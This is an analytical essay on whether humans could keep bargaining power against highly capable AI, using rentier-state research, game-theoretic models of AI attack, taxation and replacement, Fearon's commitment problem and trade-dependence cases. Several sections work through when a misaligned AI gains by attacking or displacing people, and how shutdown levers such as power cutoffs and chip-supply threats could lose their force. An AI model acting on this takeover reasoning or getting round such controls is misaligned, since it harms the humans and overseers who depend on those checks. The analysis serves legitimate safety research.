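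In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future state that lives on AI income to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or minerals instead of taxes on its people's work. A rentier state gains little revenue by building schools, and the same could be true of a state funded by AI. Unlike oil, AI income would not run out. AI could also replace the people whom even an oil state needs to run its ministries and army.

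But oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, drawing on research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. People can therefore have bargaining power even when the state does not need their work, as long as they can endanger its rulers. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to remove that threat.

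Norway is a stronger counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country is still a democracy. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strong democracies did not. Many of the countries that lead in AI or use it heavily are already democracies, so the record of poor autocracies may be a bad guide to their future.

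Another reason for doubt is that retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have considerable political influence and receive public pensions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while governments still needed people, voters would have more time to secure a share of the income from AI.

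The examples of Norway and pensioners show that people can keep an income without supplying the work that pays for it, but neither involves a government that needs almost nobody. Oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, by Drago and Laine's figures, and Norwegians still staff the courts, the police and the army. Pensioners rely on governments that need younger workers. Voters in a fully automated state would have the same legal rights, but they would depend on AI systems, or the people controlling them, to carry out what they voted for.

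## When a stronger party trades and when it takes

Property and votes protect people only if someone enforces the law. If an AI became too strong for any court or army to restrain, people would have to rely on its self-interest. Some writers think that could be enough to protect them, because even a selfish party has no reason to destroy something worth more to it intact. Their models show the conditions under which this argument holds.

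### One attack against many small trades

Salib and Goldstein begin with a game between humanity and an AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so it includes humans shutting the AI down. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
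|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. But each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against a hostile one. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is mutual attack, the one outcome where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

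Giving the AI a legal right not to be deleted may not help. Humans would still make it work for them, but on milder terms. The AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting, and humans would keep to the arrangement only if they got more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide but not if there is 3,999, even though the game is a prisoner's dilemma in both cases.

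Trade creates more to divide. If the AI can make enforceable contracts, every exchange gives each side 3 units and leaves both able to trade again. An attack gives the attacker 5,000 units once and ends the trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001 units, more than an attack would have given it, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides do best by keeping the peace.

That total values a unit in the distant future as highly as a unit today. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and remark in a note that it would generally "simply mean more iterations were required". This is true only at very low discount rates. At 0.05% a round, trade needs about 3,580 rounds to overtake an attack. At 0.1% a round, even an endless series of trades is worth only about 3,000 today, so no number of rounds is enough. Trade can overtake an attack only if the discount rate is below about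 0.06% a round. If a round lasts a day, that is about 24% a year, and even a fairly impatient AI would keep trading. If a round lasts a year, only an extraordinarily patient AI would do so.

A risk that the trade will end has the same effect as impatience. Suppose that in each round the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way to do without human work. Future trade is then worth about 3,000 to the AI, and it would gain more by attacking.

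The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. In a shorter version in the article's appendix, trade pays 4 a round for three rounds and a successful attack pays 10. A party that trades to the end earns 12, but if it could trade twice, keep the 8 it had earned and then attack, it would finish with 18. An AI that had spent its earnings on finding prime numbers would still have the primes after an attack. Its decision should therefore depend on the trades still to come, and at least 1,667 of them would always have to remain for trade to be the better choice.

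Better terms for humans also give the AI less to lose by attacking. In the earlier maintenance example, the price that was best for humans left the AI side with no gain from trade. If humans bargained the AI's share in this game down from 3 units a round to 1, it would take 5,000 rounds of trade to match an attack, and the discount rate would have to be below 0.02%.

Salib and Goldstein point out that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than an attack, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by continuing to trade. Peace therefore also requires each side to be confident that the other won't attack. If future trade is worth 5,100, a 10% chance that the other side will attack makes attacking the better choice. If it is worth 50,000, trading is better unless that chance is above about 98%. Salib and Goldstein want humans to build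 this confidence by granting AI systems rights early, while humans could still gain more by exploiting them. Because humans would be giving up that gain, an AI would have reason to trust them.

The game is meant to model AI systems of moderate power, which might escape human control but would run real risks in a war. Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails for an AI that can win a war with trivial losses, or for one with no opportunity costs, which can do everything it wants at once and so gains nothing by hiring people. They write that "we are dead either way" with such a system, whether or not it has rights.

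They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to reach that point. It would need inexpensive weapons that left the world's resources intact and worked before humans could destroy those resources in defeat. They also argue that greater capability makes an AI's time more valuable and so gives it more reason to hire people. But an AI doesn't have to be close to all-powerful to gain more by attacking than by trading. In the maintenance example, human work was worth at most one part in 200,000 of what the AI side could produce. The AI side would do better by attacking as soon as the land and energy it captured were worth slightly more than that, after subtracting the costs of the war.

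### Four ways to restrain a thief

Henry Thompson gives the example of an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and can either buy zinc or steal it. He does not assume that the two sides are closely matched, and he works through four versions, each leaving humans in a weaker position than the last.

At first, humans can still punish theft. Their threat is credible only if they would lose less by punishing the AI than by letting the theft pass. If they would lose 100 from a theft and 60 from punishing it, they will punish, so the AI buys. If they would lose 150 from punishing it, they will not, and an AI that foresees this will steal. Thompson compares this with societies that tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. An AI might use that tolerance to take a great deal through many small thefts, unless humans responded to the thefts as a series instead of one at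 a time.

Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that several equally strong AI systems each control a different area. Humans can then move some of their production to a rival's area. An AI that takes everything will lose producers, so it may prefer to skim, taking little enough that people stay.

Even if humans cannot leave, a single AI ruler may refrain from taking everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce as much again. Thompson borrows this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a secure autocrat has a stake in the prosperity of the people it robs. In Thompson's model, such an AI taxes people and gives them nothing in return, but leaves them enough to make production worthwhile.

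The same condition decides whether the AI holds back in both cases. Let S be what it gets in the period when it takes everything, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in every period from skimming or taxing. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit received next period. Holding back pays if:

T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

This simplifies to:

δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

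If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI taxes only if its discount factor is at least 70 ÷ 90, or about 0.78. With a discount factor of 0.8, taxing is worth 150 to the AI and taking everything is worth 140, so it taxes. With a discount factor of 0.7, the values are 100 and 123, so it takes everything. The more property there is to seize, the more patient the AI has to be to prefer taxing. If people owned land and power stations that raised S to 1,000, the threshold would rise to 0.98.

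Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. That is plausible for an AI whose position is secure, but one that expected a rival or a newer model to displace it might take what it could first.

In both of these models, the AI "never trades", because skimming and taxing both bring in more than buying at the market price. When rival AIs control different areas, humans have some bargaining power because they can move to an area where the AI takes less. Under a single ruler, they have no bargaining power and survive as a source of revenue.

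Thompson accepts that slavery fits the same logic. A patient owner would give people food, health care and education, but only as far as these increased what the owner could extract. In Thompson's words, self-interest would be "a shield against gratuitous cruelty". These models support the claim that a selfish ruler would keep productive people alive, but not the claim that being productive would let those people bargain.

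In the last model, the AI again pays humans. It has only one opportunity to take from them, so it has no stake in their future output. If people produce a large stock of zinc, the AI will steal it. They therefore make only what they need for themselves unless the AI pays in advance, which it has reason to do because it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. Thompson adapts the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial Africa.

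It makes sense for the AI to pay humans in advance for zinc if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as what the AI would get by ignoring them. If the deal is worth 50 on delivery and ignoring humans is worth 40, the AI pays as long as its discount factor is at least 0.8. Humans deliver because otherwise the AI would seize what little they have.

This gives people bargaining power even against an AI that no one can punish. But the model leaves out that a very strong AI might threaten people who refuse to produce, as slave owners did, or take the land they live on and use it for something else.

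Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People might then pay it to stop, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that has no use for anything they own or do.

### When replacement pays better than taxation

Thompson concludes that full confiscation occurs only when humans cannot punish the AI, humans cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. This conclusion depends on the AI's income falling after it takes everything, as it does in Thompson's models because humans are the only producers. But an AI might be able to replace them with more productive machines.

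Thompson does not work through this possibility, so the figures here are an added illustration. In this example, the AI can spend 200 once to clear the land that people use and build machines there. From the next period on, the machines yield 35 a period, compared with the 30 it could collect in taxes. For simplicity, the example ignores any property the AI seizes. The table shows what each choice is worth to the AI today.

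| Discount factor | Tax humans | Take everything once | Replace humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 123 | −118 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 140 | −60 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 290 | 465 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 1,090 | 3,265 |

An AI with a discount factor of 0.7 plunders people. At 0.8 or 0.95 it taxes them, and at 0.99 it replaces them. With these numbers, people avoid both plunder and replacement only if the discount factor is between about 0.78 and 0.98. If the AI also seized 100 units of their property when it replaced them, the upper limit would fall to 0.96.

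So an AI's patience can harm people as well as protect them. A patient AI gives more weight to the taxes it would collect in the distant future, but also to the machines' extra output. Patience protects people only while they are the best use of the resources they occupy. If the machines yielded 25 a period instead of 35, no degree of patience would make replacing people worthwhile.

Thompson gives a reason the yield might be low. An AI may be better than people at producing zinc, but its processing power could have far more valuable uses, such as interstellar engineering. Comparative advantage would then favour leaving the zinc to humans. This is a fair point about the AI's attention, and the value of any work it gives up for the machines should be subtracted from their yield. But the calculation must also include the land and energy that people use.

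Two castaways on an island with food for two have good reason to cooperate. But if one could split into two equally capable people, that castaway could feed the copy with the other's food, and would gain more by cooperating only if the other's work were worth more than the copy's. An AI that can run on more chips is in a similar position if the resources people use could power or house those chips.

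The result depends on land being scarce, because with plenty of empty land the AI could build its machines there and go on taxing people. The result also depends on the cost of replacing people, which could fall as technology improves. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would tax people when replacing them cost 200, but would replace them once the cost fell below 65. People could therefore live under a stable and fairly mild ruler for a long time and then lose everything, even if the ruler's goals and patience stayed the same.

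Rival AI systems would not necessarily preserve human bargaining power. If they all had the same machines, people who fled one AI would find the next also weighing what it could gain from them against what else it could do with their land. It matters little whether an AI taxes people or buys their work, because it has to make the same comparison either way.

### Ants, horses and a little sunlight

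The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about energy in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. If a superintelligent AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to let sunlight reach Earth would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but that does not mean he would hand it over.

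Humans might offer something in return for the sunlight. In a passage discussed in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, Yudkowsky replies that comparative advantage does not imply that Earth could use that sunlight to make more of what the AI wants than the AI could make itself. Comparative advantage also did not keep horses from being sent to the glue factory when cars arrived.

The essay on horses agrees that trade would not make humans safe, but argues that the theory of comparative advantage does not apply to horses, because they were never free to walk away. It imagines an English dictator who conquers Portugal instead of trading with it. The dictator would still want each country to do the work it was relatively best at, but would also decide whether the Portuguese gained, because their alternative to cooperating would be death rather than self-sufficiency. Comparative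 advantage can therefore explain who would do the work without showing that they would be paid for it. Similarly, if humans could make better use of some sunlight, a superintelligence could probably force them to do so.

Defenders of trade think this exaggerates what force can achieve. Grace argues that much of the value of trade comes from combining one party's needs with another's abilities, and that killing the other party destroys this value. People who expect the strong simply to take what they want miss this because they picture trade as a swap of things that already exist. Even an unskilled party has something to sell if it can communicate, because it can agree to get out of the way. Ants cannot understand such an offer, and they may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier.

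Some defenders make the same case with mosquitoes. People would happily supply them with stored animal blood if they would stop biting in return. The deal is impossible because mosquitoes cannot make or keep an agreement, not because humans are vastly stronger.

These examples show that trade requires communication and commitment, and that great inequality does not rule it out. They do not show that communication would be enough to protect the weaker side. If ants could talk, a homeowner might offer them a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house, which would make them better off. The homeowner might instead threaten to poison them if they stayed. An agreement to leave under that threat would still count as trade, and leaving would be better for the ants than staying, but they would be worse off than if the homeowner had never come.

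A weaker party can also be useful without an agreement. Grace mentions that farmers have used ants to control pests since about 400 AD. Beekeepers cannot negotiate with bees, but they house and protect them and take some of their honey. This arrangement resembles Thompson's tax more than a market, and it lasts as long as the honey and pollination are worth the effort.

If people found a way to eradicate mosquitoes, they might also prefer that to the mosquito deal. Defenders answer that better technology might make blood cheaper too, so eradication would not necessarily become the better option. But people would have to supply blood forever, whereas they would pay for eradication once. Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 would spend up to about 100 units today to avoid spending 1 unit in every period. As with replacement, a permanent solution becomes more attractive the more patient the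 stronger side is.

Much of the disagreement arises because Grace's argument applies to people's skills, while Yudkowsky's applies to what they own, such as land and sunlight, which are just as useful without their owner. An AI would have to weigh what it could gain by trading for people's skills against what it could gain by taking their resources.

### Why promises fail when power shifts

A party that is growing stronger may be unable to make a promise that anyone should believe, so failed commitment could block trade between humans and AI even though both can make promises. The political scientist James Fearon described this problem in a 1995 paper on why rational states go to war.

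War is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides could have shared. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80% chance of defeating Weakville. If they fight over 100 units, war destroys 20 and the winner takes what is left, so Strongland can expect 64 and Weakville 16. Both would do better with any agreement that gives Strongland between 64 and 84, with the rest going to Weakville.

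Even a country that is almost certain to win a war should prefer a settlement, as *Freeing Thucydides* notes, but the settlement could be very bad for the other side. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy 20 of the 100 units at stake, a settlement could leave humans with between 0.8 and 20.8 units. If war would destroy only 1 unit, humans could get only between about 1 and 2, even though both sides would still gain from peace.

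Fearon gave two main reasons why states fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win, because each has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), expects both problems to be severe between humans and AI, because AI abilities are hard to measure and may grow quickly or in sudden jumps. Goldstein limits the analysis to AI of roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger side would lose so little in a war that the model would no longer be of much use.

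Suppose that humans and an AI share 100 units a year, and that a war would permanently reduce the total to 80, all of which would go to the winner. Humans have a 70% chance of winning this year, but after another year of AI progress they will have only a 10% chance. They can expect 56 units a year if they fight now. The AI offers them 60 a year to keep the peace, which would leave it with 40, more than the 24 it could expect from war. Both sides would be better off if the agreement lasted.

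But it will not last, because next year the AI will be able to expect 72 units a year from war and will no longer settle for 40. Humans will then get at most 28 and possibly only 8. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units in the first year, they would get no more than 352 over ten years, compared with an expected 560 from fighting now. Humans therefore have a reason to attack, even though both sides know all the figures and neither has lied. An AI that understands this may strike first.

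Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this trap because it makes both sides richer. It can help, but that depends on how the gains are divided as well as how large they are. If trade added 50 units a year that would disappear in a war, the most that humans could get after the shift would rise from 28 to 78, which would be better than fighting now. But the least they could get would still be 8, because the AI would only need to offer them what they could expect from war. So humans would have reason to keep the peace only if they expected to get a large share of the gains from trade even after losing most of their military power.

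Thompson suggests that an AI might bind itself, for example by fixing its tax rate or promising due process, so that people would feel safe enough to invest. Rulers have sometimes accepted such limits for that reason. But if nobody can punish the AI for breaking its promise, the promise is reliable only as long as the AI expects human investment to be worth more than what it could take. An increase in its power, or a cheaper way to replace people, could quickly change that.

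Some proposed remedies are meant to slow or prevent the shift in power. Goldstein recommends limits on increases in AI capabilities and better ways to measure them. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to trade but not to improve themselves, and would forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, since an early violation might do no visible harm.

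Other remedies would give an AI more to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein note that an off switch would not have to be perfectly reliable, because even a moderate chance of shutdown would make war risky for an AI. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing that production would hurt an AI badly but people much less, since they can manage with ordinary chips or none. The threat could work even if human labour were worthless to the AI, but only until the AI could protect the factories or build its own.

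## How unequal dependence becomes power

A threat to chip production would give humans a kind of leverage over AI that countries often use against each other. Economists and political scientists have studied such leverage since the 1940s and still disagree about how much obedience it produces.

### The power to stop trading

The classic account of how unequal dependence becomes power is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). It describes two ways trade can make a country powerful. The *supply effect* comes from imports that strengthen the country, such as oil for its army. The *influence effect* comes from being able to end the trade. Any government can close its borders to another country's goods, and a partner that would suffer badly from this has a reason to keep that government content.

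For Hirschman, a country's dependence on trade was the same as its gain from trade, since the gain is what it would lose if the trade stopped. Suppose that trade raises a small country's income from 20 to 50 and gives its large partner a gain of 40. The small country would lose 30 if the trade stopped. If the large partner then offers better prices that raise the small country's income to 80, the small country is richer, but it would lose 60 from a break, while the large partner would lose only 10. A country can therefore gain influence by offering generous terms. The hundred humans who sold maintenance to an AI economy at the best possible price were an extreme case, because they would have lost nearly everything from a break and the AI side would have lost nothing.

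Hirschman's main evidence was German trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. In 1938 Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52% of its imports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. Germany often paid more than the world price, and it paid through accounts that its suppliers could spend only on German goods. German companies also encouraged farmers in Romania and Bulgaria to grow soybeans for the German market, and farmers who had done so could not quickly find another buyer.

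Germany did not plan all of this as a bid for power. In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, the political scientist Wagner (1988) quotes Hirschman's explanation that debt and a weak currency drew Germany towards countries in the same position even before Hitler took office. Hirschman thought power was "potentially inherent" in ordinary trade between big and small countries. By the same reasoning, an AI economy could gain the means to dominate people without any wish to do so.

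### Who can adapt to a break

The loss on the day trade stops can be a poor guide to the loss a year later. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish *sensitivity*, which is how much an outside change hurts a country before it changes its policies, from *vulnerability*, which is how much the change still hurts after the country has adapted as well as it can.

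Keohane and Nye imagined two countries that each import 35% of their oil. A rise in the oil price hurts both equally at first. If one can switch to its own energy sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, only the second is highly vulnerable. Vulnerability matters more for bargaining than the initial harm, because it determines who can hold out. For example, a break in trade might make one party lose 100 in the first year and 5 a year after that, while the other loses 40 every year. The second party loses less at first, but after ten years it has lost 400, compared with 145 for the first.

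There is an exception when people could not survive the initial loss. They cannot wait a year for food or clean water, so suddenly losing the systems that supply them could force people to surrender long before they had adapted. An AI with backups might survive a long shutdown if somebody eventually turned it back on.

Adapting can also mean changing the rules, so a party strong enough to rewrite an agreement is less vulnerable than the agreement's terms suggest. In the late 1960s, speculation against the dollar put the United States under pressure because it had promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold. In 1971 it stopped doing so. Keohane and Nye concluded that the country had been sensitive to the pressure but not very vulnerable to it.

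### Measuring the imbalance

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, turned Hirschman's idea into a number that economists can calculate for almost any pair of countries. In their model, companies first place their import orders at market prices. A political dispute may then arise between two governments. Either can incur a fixed cost to open negotiations and threaten to withhold one category of exports, and the other can threaten to retaliate. Because importers cannot change their orders in time, both governments prefer to settle, and they agree on a payment or political concession that splits the benefit of avoiding the sanctions equally.

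The expected payment from country n to country i is country i's power over country n:

power of i over n ≈ (1 ÷ 2K) × Σ [(sₙᵢ − sᵢₙ) ÷ θ]

The sum runs over all K categories of goods. For each category, sₙᵢ is the share of n's spending on traded goods that goes to imports from i, and sᵢₙ is the share of i's spending that goes to imports from n. The trade elasticity θ measures how easily buyers can switch to another country's version of the good. Goods that make up 6% of a country's spending count for 3 in the sum if θ is 2, but for only 0.6 if θ is 10. Swapping the two countries reverses the sign of the sum, so any power one country has over the other is matched by an equal weakness on the other side.

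Liu and Yang used trade records from 2001 to 2021 to estimate countries' power, replacing total spending with total imports because good spending data are scarce. They found that China has more power over most countries than the relative size of its economy would suggest, and the United States has less. Taiwan is powerful because it dominates semiconductors, even though its economy is small.

They then compared these figures with a database of dealings between governments reported in newspapers, such as requests for meetings, appeals for cooperation and offers of mediation. When the imbalance between two countries grew by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, their dealings increased by 38.4% the following year. The link was stronger for goods that buyers find hard to replace, including complex products and those on a US government list of critical goods. To check that politics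 was not driving the trade, Liu and Yang also predicted each imbalance from what a country had imported before 2000 and how its suppliers' worldwide exports later changed, and the result held.

This is good evidence that governments pay attention to unequal dependence, but it does not show that the stronger side gets its way. Liu and Yang could count negotiations but not judge who won them, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the talks.

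They also found that governments try to escape dependence when they expect trouble. When a close election in one country brought in a new government and worsened its relations with another, the second country gained trade power over the first in the following years, mostly by importing less. A weaker side's leverage is therefore likely to shrink when relations sour, which is when it needs that leverage most.

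### A cheap good that stopped factories

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors and guided missiles. In 2010, during a territorial dispute, China halted rare earth exports to Japan. Japan got about 87% of its supply from China, and Liu and Yang report that China controlled 97% of world production and exports, so Japan had almost no other suppliers to buy from in the short run.

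China used this position again in April 2025, two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs. It began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Deliveries of magnets fell sharply, and Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week in May. In the negotiations that followed, the United States lifted new limits on selling chip-design software to China. China announced much broader controls in October, then suspended them for a year as part of a deal. Under the same deal, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

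The US Geological Survey estimated that the United States imported only $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, about one dollar in every 20,000 it spent on imported goods. That figure leaves out the metals inside imported magnets and motors, but the trade is still small when they are included.

Liu and Yang's formula would give almost no weight to a good like this. Even with an elasticity of 0.1, the good would count for less than a sixth as much as an ordinary good that makes up 1% of imports and has an elasticity of 3. The formula starts from what consumers lose when they can't buy the good itself, but a carmaker that can't buy a magnet loses the sale of the car.

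The metals' low value may even have helped to create the leverage, because few companies wanted to spend years learning to refine metals that China sold cheaply and in small quantities. Human work could likewise create leverage even if it is worth as little to an AI economy as estimated earlier. In the maintenance example, the AI side could replace the humans at once by reassigning a few of its units. If replacing them took several years of retraining or rebuilding, and other production stopped in the meantime, the same small contribution could give the humans far more bargaining power.

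But buyers have adapted. After 2010, Japan helped finance the Australian mining company Lynas, and over the next decade or so Japan cut China's share of its rare earth supply from about 90% to about 60%. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company planned to open a large magnet factory in 2028. An article on interest.co.nz about Hirschman's relevance today describes governments stockpiling rare earths and moving trade towards friendly countries.

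These efforts are slow, and fifteen years after the first shock, China could still stop a car plant in Chicago. But each time China used the threat, it gave its targets a reason to pay for alternatives that had seemed too expensive. An AI system, or a company that owned one, would have the same reason to replace human suppliers who had threatened to stop work.

### The same trade before and after AI can run the plants

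By Liu and Yang's measure, human leverage could reverse quickly. Suppose chips and electricity from human-run plants make up 10% of everything the AI side uses, other human work makes up 2%, and AI services make up 20% of what humans use. These figures and the elasticities are invented, and the formula is only approximate for shares this large.

At first the AI side cannot run a chip plant or a power grid, so the elasticity for those goods is only 0.5. Later it can run them, and the elasticity rises to 10 while everything else stays the same. The table leaves out the factor of 1 ÷ 2K, which would not affect the comparison.

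| | AI cannot run the plants | AI can run the plants |
|---|---|---|
| AI side's dependence for chips and power | 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 |
| AI side's dependence for other human work | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 |
| Humans' dependence on AI services | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 |
| Humans' power over the AI side | +10.4 | −8.6 |

In the second column, humans still make all the chips and electricity they made before, at the same price, so the trade figures are unchanged. But humans, who could previously threaten to break off trade, would now fear a break. This happens even if the AI side never builds a plant, as long as everyone knows that it could.

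The change would probably be gradual, because AI might be able to run a power station years before it could build a chip factory. Humans might also come to rely more on AI in the meantime, which would make the reversal happen sooner.

### Which human-held inputs would be hard to replace

A good source of leverage for humans would be something the AI would take a long time to replace. Withholding it would soon hurt the AI but do little harm to humans. None of the obvious candidates does well on all three criteria.

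| What humans supply | How soon AI would feel the loss | How hard it is to replace | Cost to humans of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Within minutes, apart from backup power | Moderate: data centres can have their own power stations | Low if operators can cut off data centres alone |
| Advanced chips | Over years, as old chips fail or fall behind | Very hard | Moderate: people can manage with older chips |
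| Repairs, mining and construction | From days to years | Depends on the progress of robots | High if people need the same services |
| Know-how | At once, if AI has not yet learned it | Impossible to take back once AI has it | Low |
| Legal permission | As soon as someone enforces it | AI could ignore it if nobody can enforce it | Low |

Cutting off electricity is the fastest way for people to put pressure on AI systems. A grid operator can disconnect a data centre without cutting power to the hospital next door, though the hospital would lose any AI services the data centre provided. The threat weakens as data centres get their own generators, which companies already have commercial reasons to build.

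Cutting off the supply of chips would work more slowly. An AI could go on using the chips it had, but it would stop growing and eventually decline. Chips would also be the hardest input to replace. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys parts from thousands of suppliers. An AI that had read every published paper would still lack much of what the engineers in those firms know from practice. Their knowledge could protect human leverage for years, although AI could learn from them while helping them.

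Particular companies and countries, rather than humanity as a whole, hold much of this leverage. ASML or Taiwan could demand a high price for its cooperation and keep the proceeds. Workers have much less leverage if an employer can easily replace them with other people. Similarly, if a utility in one state refused to supply a data centre, the owner could look for a utility in the next state. Humans could use these inputs to protect everyone only if those who controlled them agreed to act together.

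For now, people also do the bargaining on the AI side. Chipmakers and utilities bargain with the companies that own AI systems, and those companies are spending heavily on chips, robots and power. Each investment may make sense for the company that makes it, but together the investments could remove the need for human suppliers before any AI bargains for itself.

### Why dependence may not buy political influence

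Wagner argued that Hirschman had skipped a step. The less dependent party can usually get a larger share of the gains from trade, but it may not be able to get political concessions as well.

Suppose two countries gain 100 from trade, and bargaining gives 70 to the stronger, less dependent one and 30 to the weaker one. The stronger country then asks for the weaker one's vote at the United Nations, and casting that vote would make the weaker country worse off by the equivalent of 10. If the stronger country got the vote without giving anything in return, the weaker one would be left with 20. But a country with the bargaining power to do that could already have taken 80 in money.

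The stronger country therefore has to compensate the weaker one for its vote, for instance by accepting a smaller share of the gains. It will do so only if it values the vote at more than 10. If it values the vote at 5, there is no deal, however dependent the weaker country is. If it values the vote at 20, there is a deal, even if the weaker country had started with 70 and the stronger one with 30. Unequal dependence affects how much each side gets overall, but not whether the stronger country takes part of its share as political concessions.

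Wagner's proof assumes that the two sides never pass up an agreement that would leave both better off, and that each knows the other's position. Real negotiations are messier. Wagner also warned that a government may value a supply of oil very differently than the market does, especially if it has to ration what is left.

The argument also applies only once the stronger side has fully used its economic advantage. Wagner points out that a large country that has already set its tariffs to get the best possible terms has no trade leverage left for other purposes. In Liu and Yang's model, companies trade at competitive prices, so governments still have an unused advantage. The concession in that model is also a simple transfer, in which one side gains as much as the other loses. The two results are therefore compatible. An AI side that had been trading with people at market prices would be in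 the position Liu and Yang describe, with a great deal of unused leverage.

Even if Wagner's result applied, it would offer humans little protection. The weaker side could still get only a small share of the gains, and it would make political concessions wherever the stronger side valued them more than the weaker side did. Suppose that an AI would gain 50 from the repeal of a safety rule, and that people value the rule at 10 because they think the accident it guards against is unlikely. Both sides would gain from a sale at any price in between. People could choose to sell one such rule after another, and they would have less control over the AI after every sale. Poverty would make this more likely, since poor people need the money more.

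### Why weaker countries often hold out

Hirschman (1978), in *Beyond asymmetry*, criticised his earlier book for ignoring the forces that unequal dependence creates against itself. A weaker country may want its freedom more than the stronger one wants to dominate it. It may also give the relationship more attention, because it can concentrate its diplomatic skill on one or two important partners while a great power has interests all over the world.

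Several cases in East Asia fit these second thoughts. In *Balance of Power Politics and the Rise of China* (2006), the political scientist Robert Ross compared how the region's smaller states responded to a stronger China. Ross found that growing trade alone did not bring them over to China's side, and that they moved closer to it where they were also exposed to its military power. In 2016 South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system over the objections of China, its largest trading partner. China restricted tourism and pressured a South Korean retailer that had provided the land. South Korea installed the system anyway, though in 2017 it told China it was not considering adding more.

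Russia had a similar experience with gas. Karen Smith Stegen's *Deconstructing the "energy weapon"* (2011) examined what a supplier must do to turn gas into political concessions, and found that Russia's customers had seldom made them. A much larger test came in 2022, when Russia cut most of its pipeline deliveries to the European Union after invading Ukraine, but European governments kept supporting Ukraine. Russian pipelines supplied more than 40% of the EU's imported gas in 2021 and about 8% in 2023.

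Resistance was expensive. Gas prices rose to more than ten times their usual level in the summer of 2022, and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros to protect households and companies. Europe could bear the expense because it was rich and could buy gas from Norway, the United States and elsewhere. Russia also depended on Europe, because it could not quickly send the same gas to Asia.

Humans facing AI might have some of these escapes, but most would be narrower. People would probably care more about their freedom than an AI cared about ruling them. That would help if the AI wanted something only willing people can give, such as skilled work or a signature, but much less if it wanted their land. Concentrating harder on the relationship would also give humans only a weak advantage. A foreign ministry has a limited number of diplomats, but an AI could assign as many copies of itself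 to human affairs as it thought worthwhile, though the chips running them would be unavailable for other work.

South Korea and its neighbours could resist China partly because the United States backed them. The only protector strong enough to help people resist a far more capable AI might be another AI, and people would then depend on that one. Having several AI suppliers would still be useful, because if one withdrew its services or raised its price, people could turn to another, as Europe turned to Norway. This works only if the suppliers do not act together.

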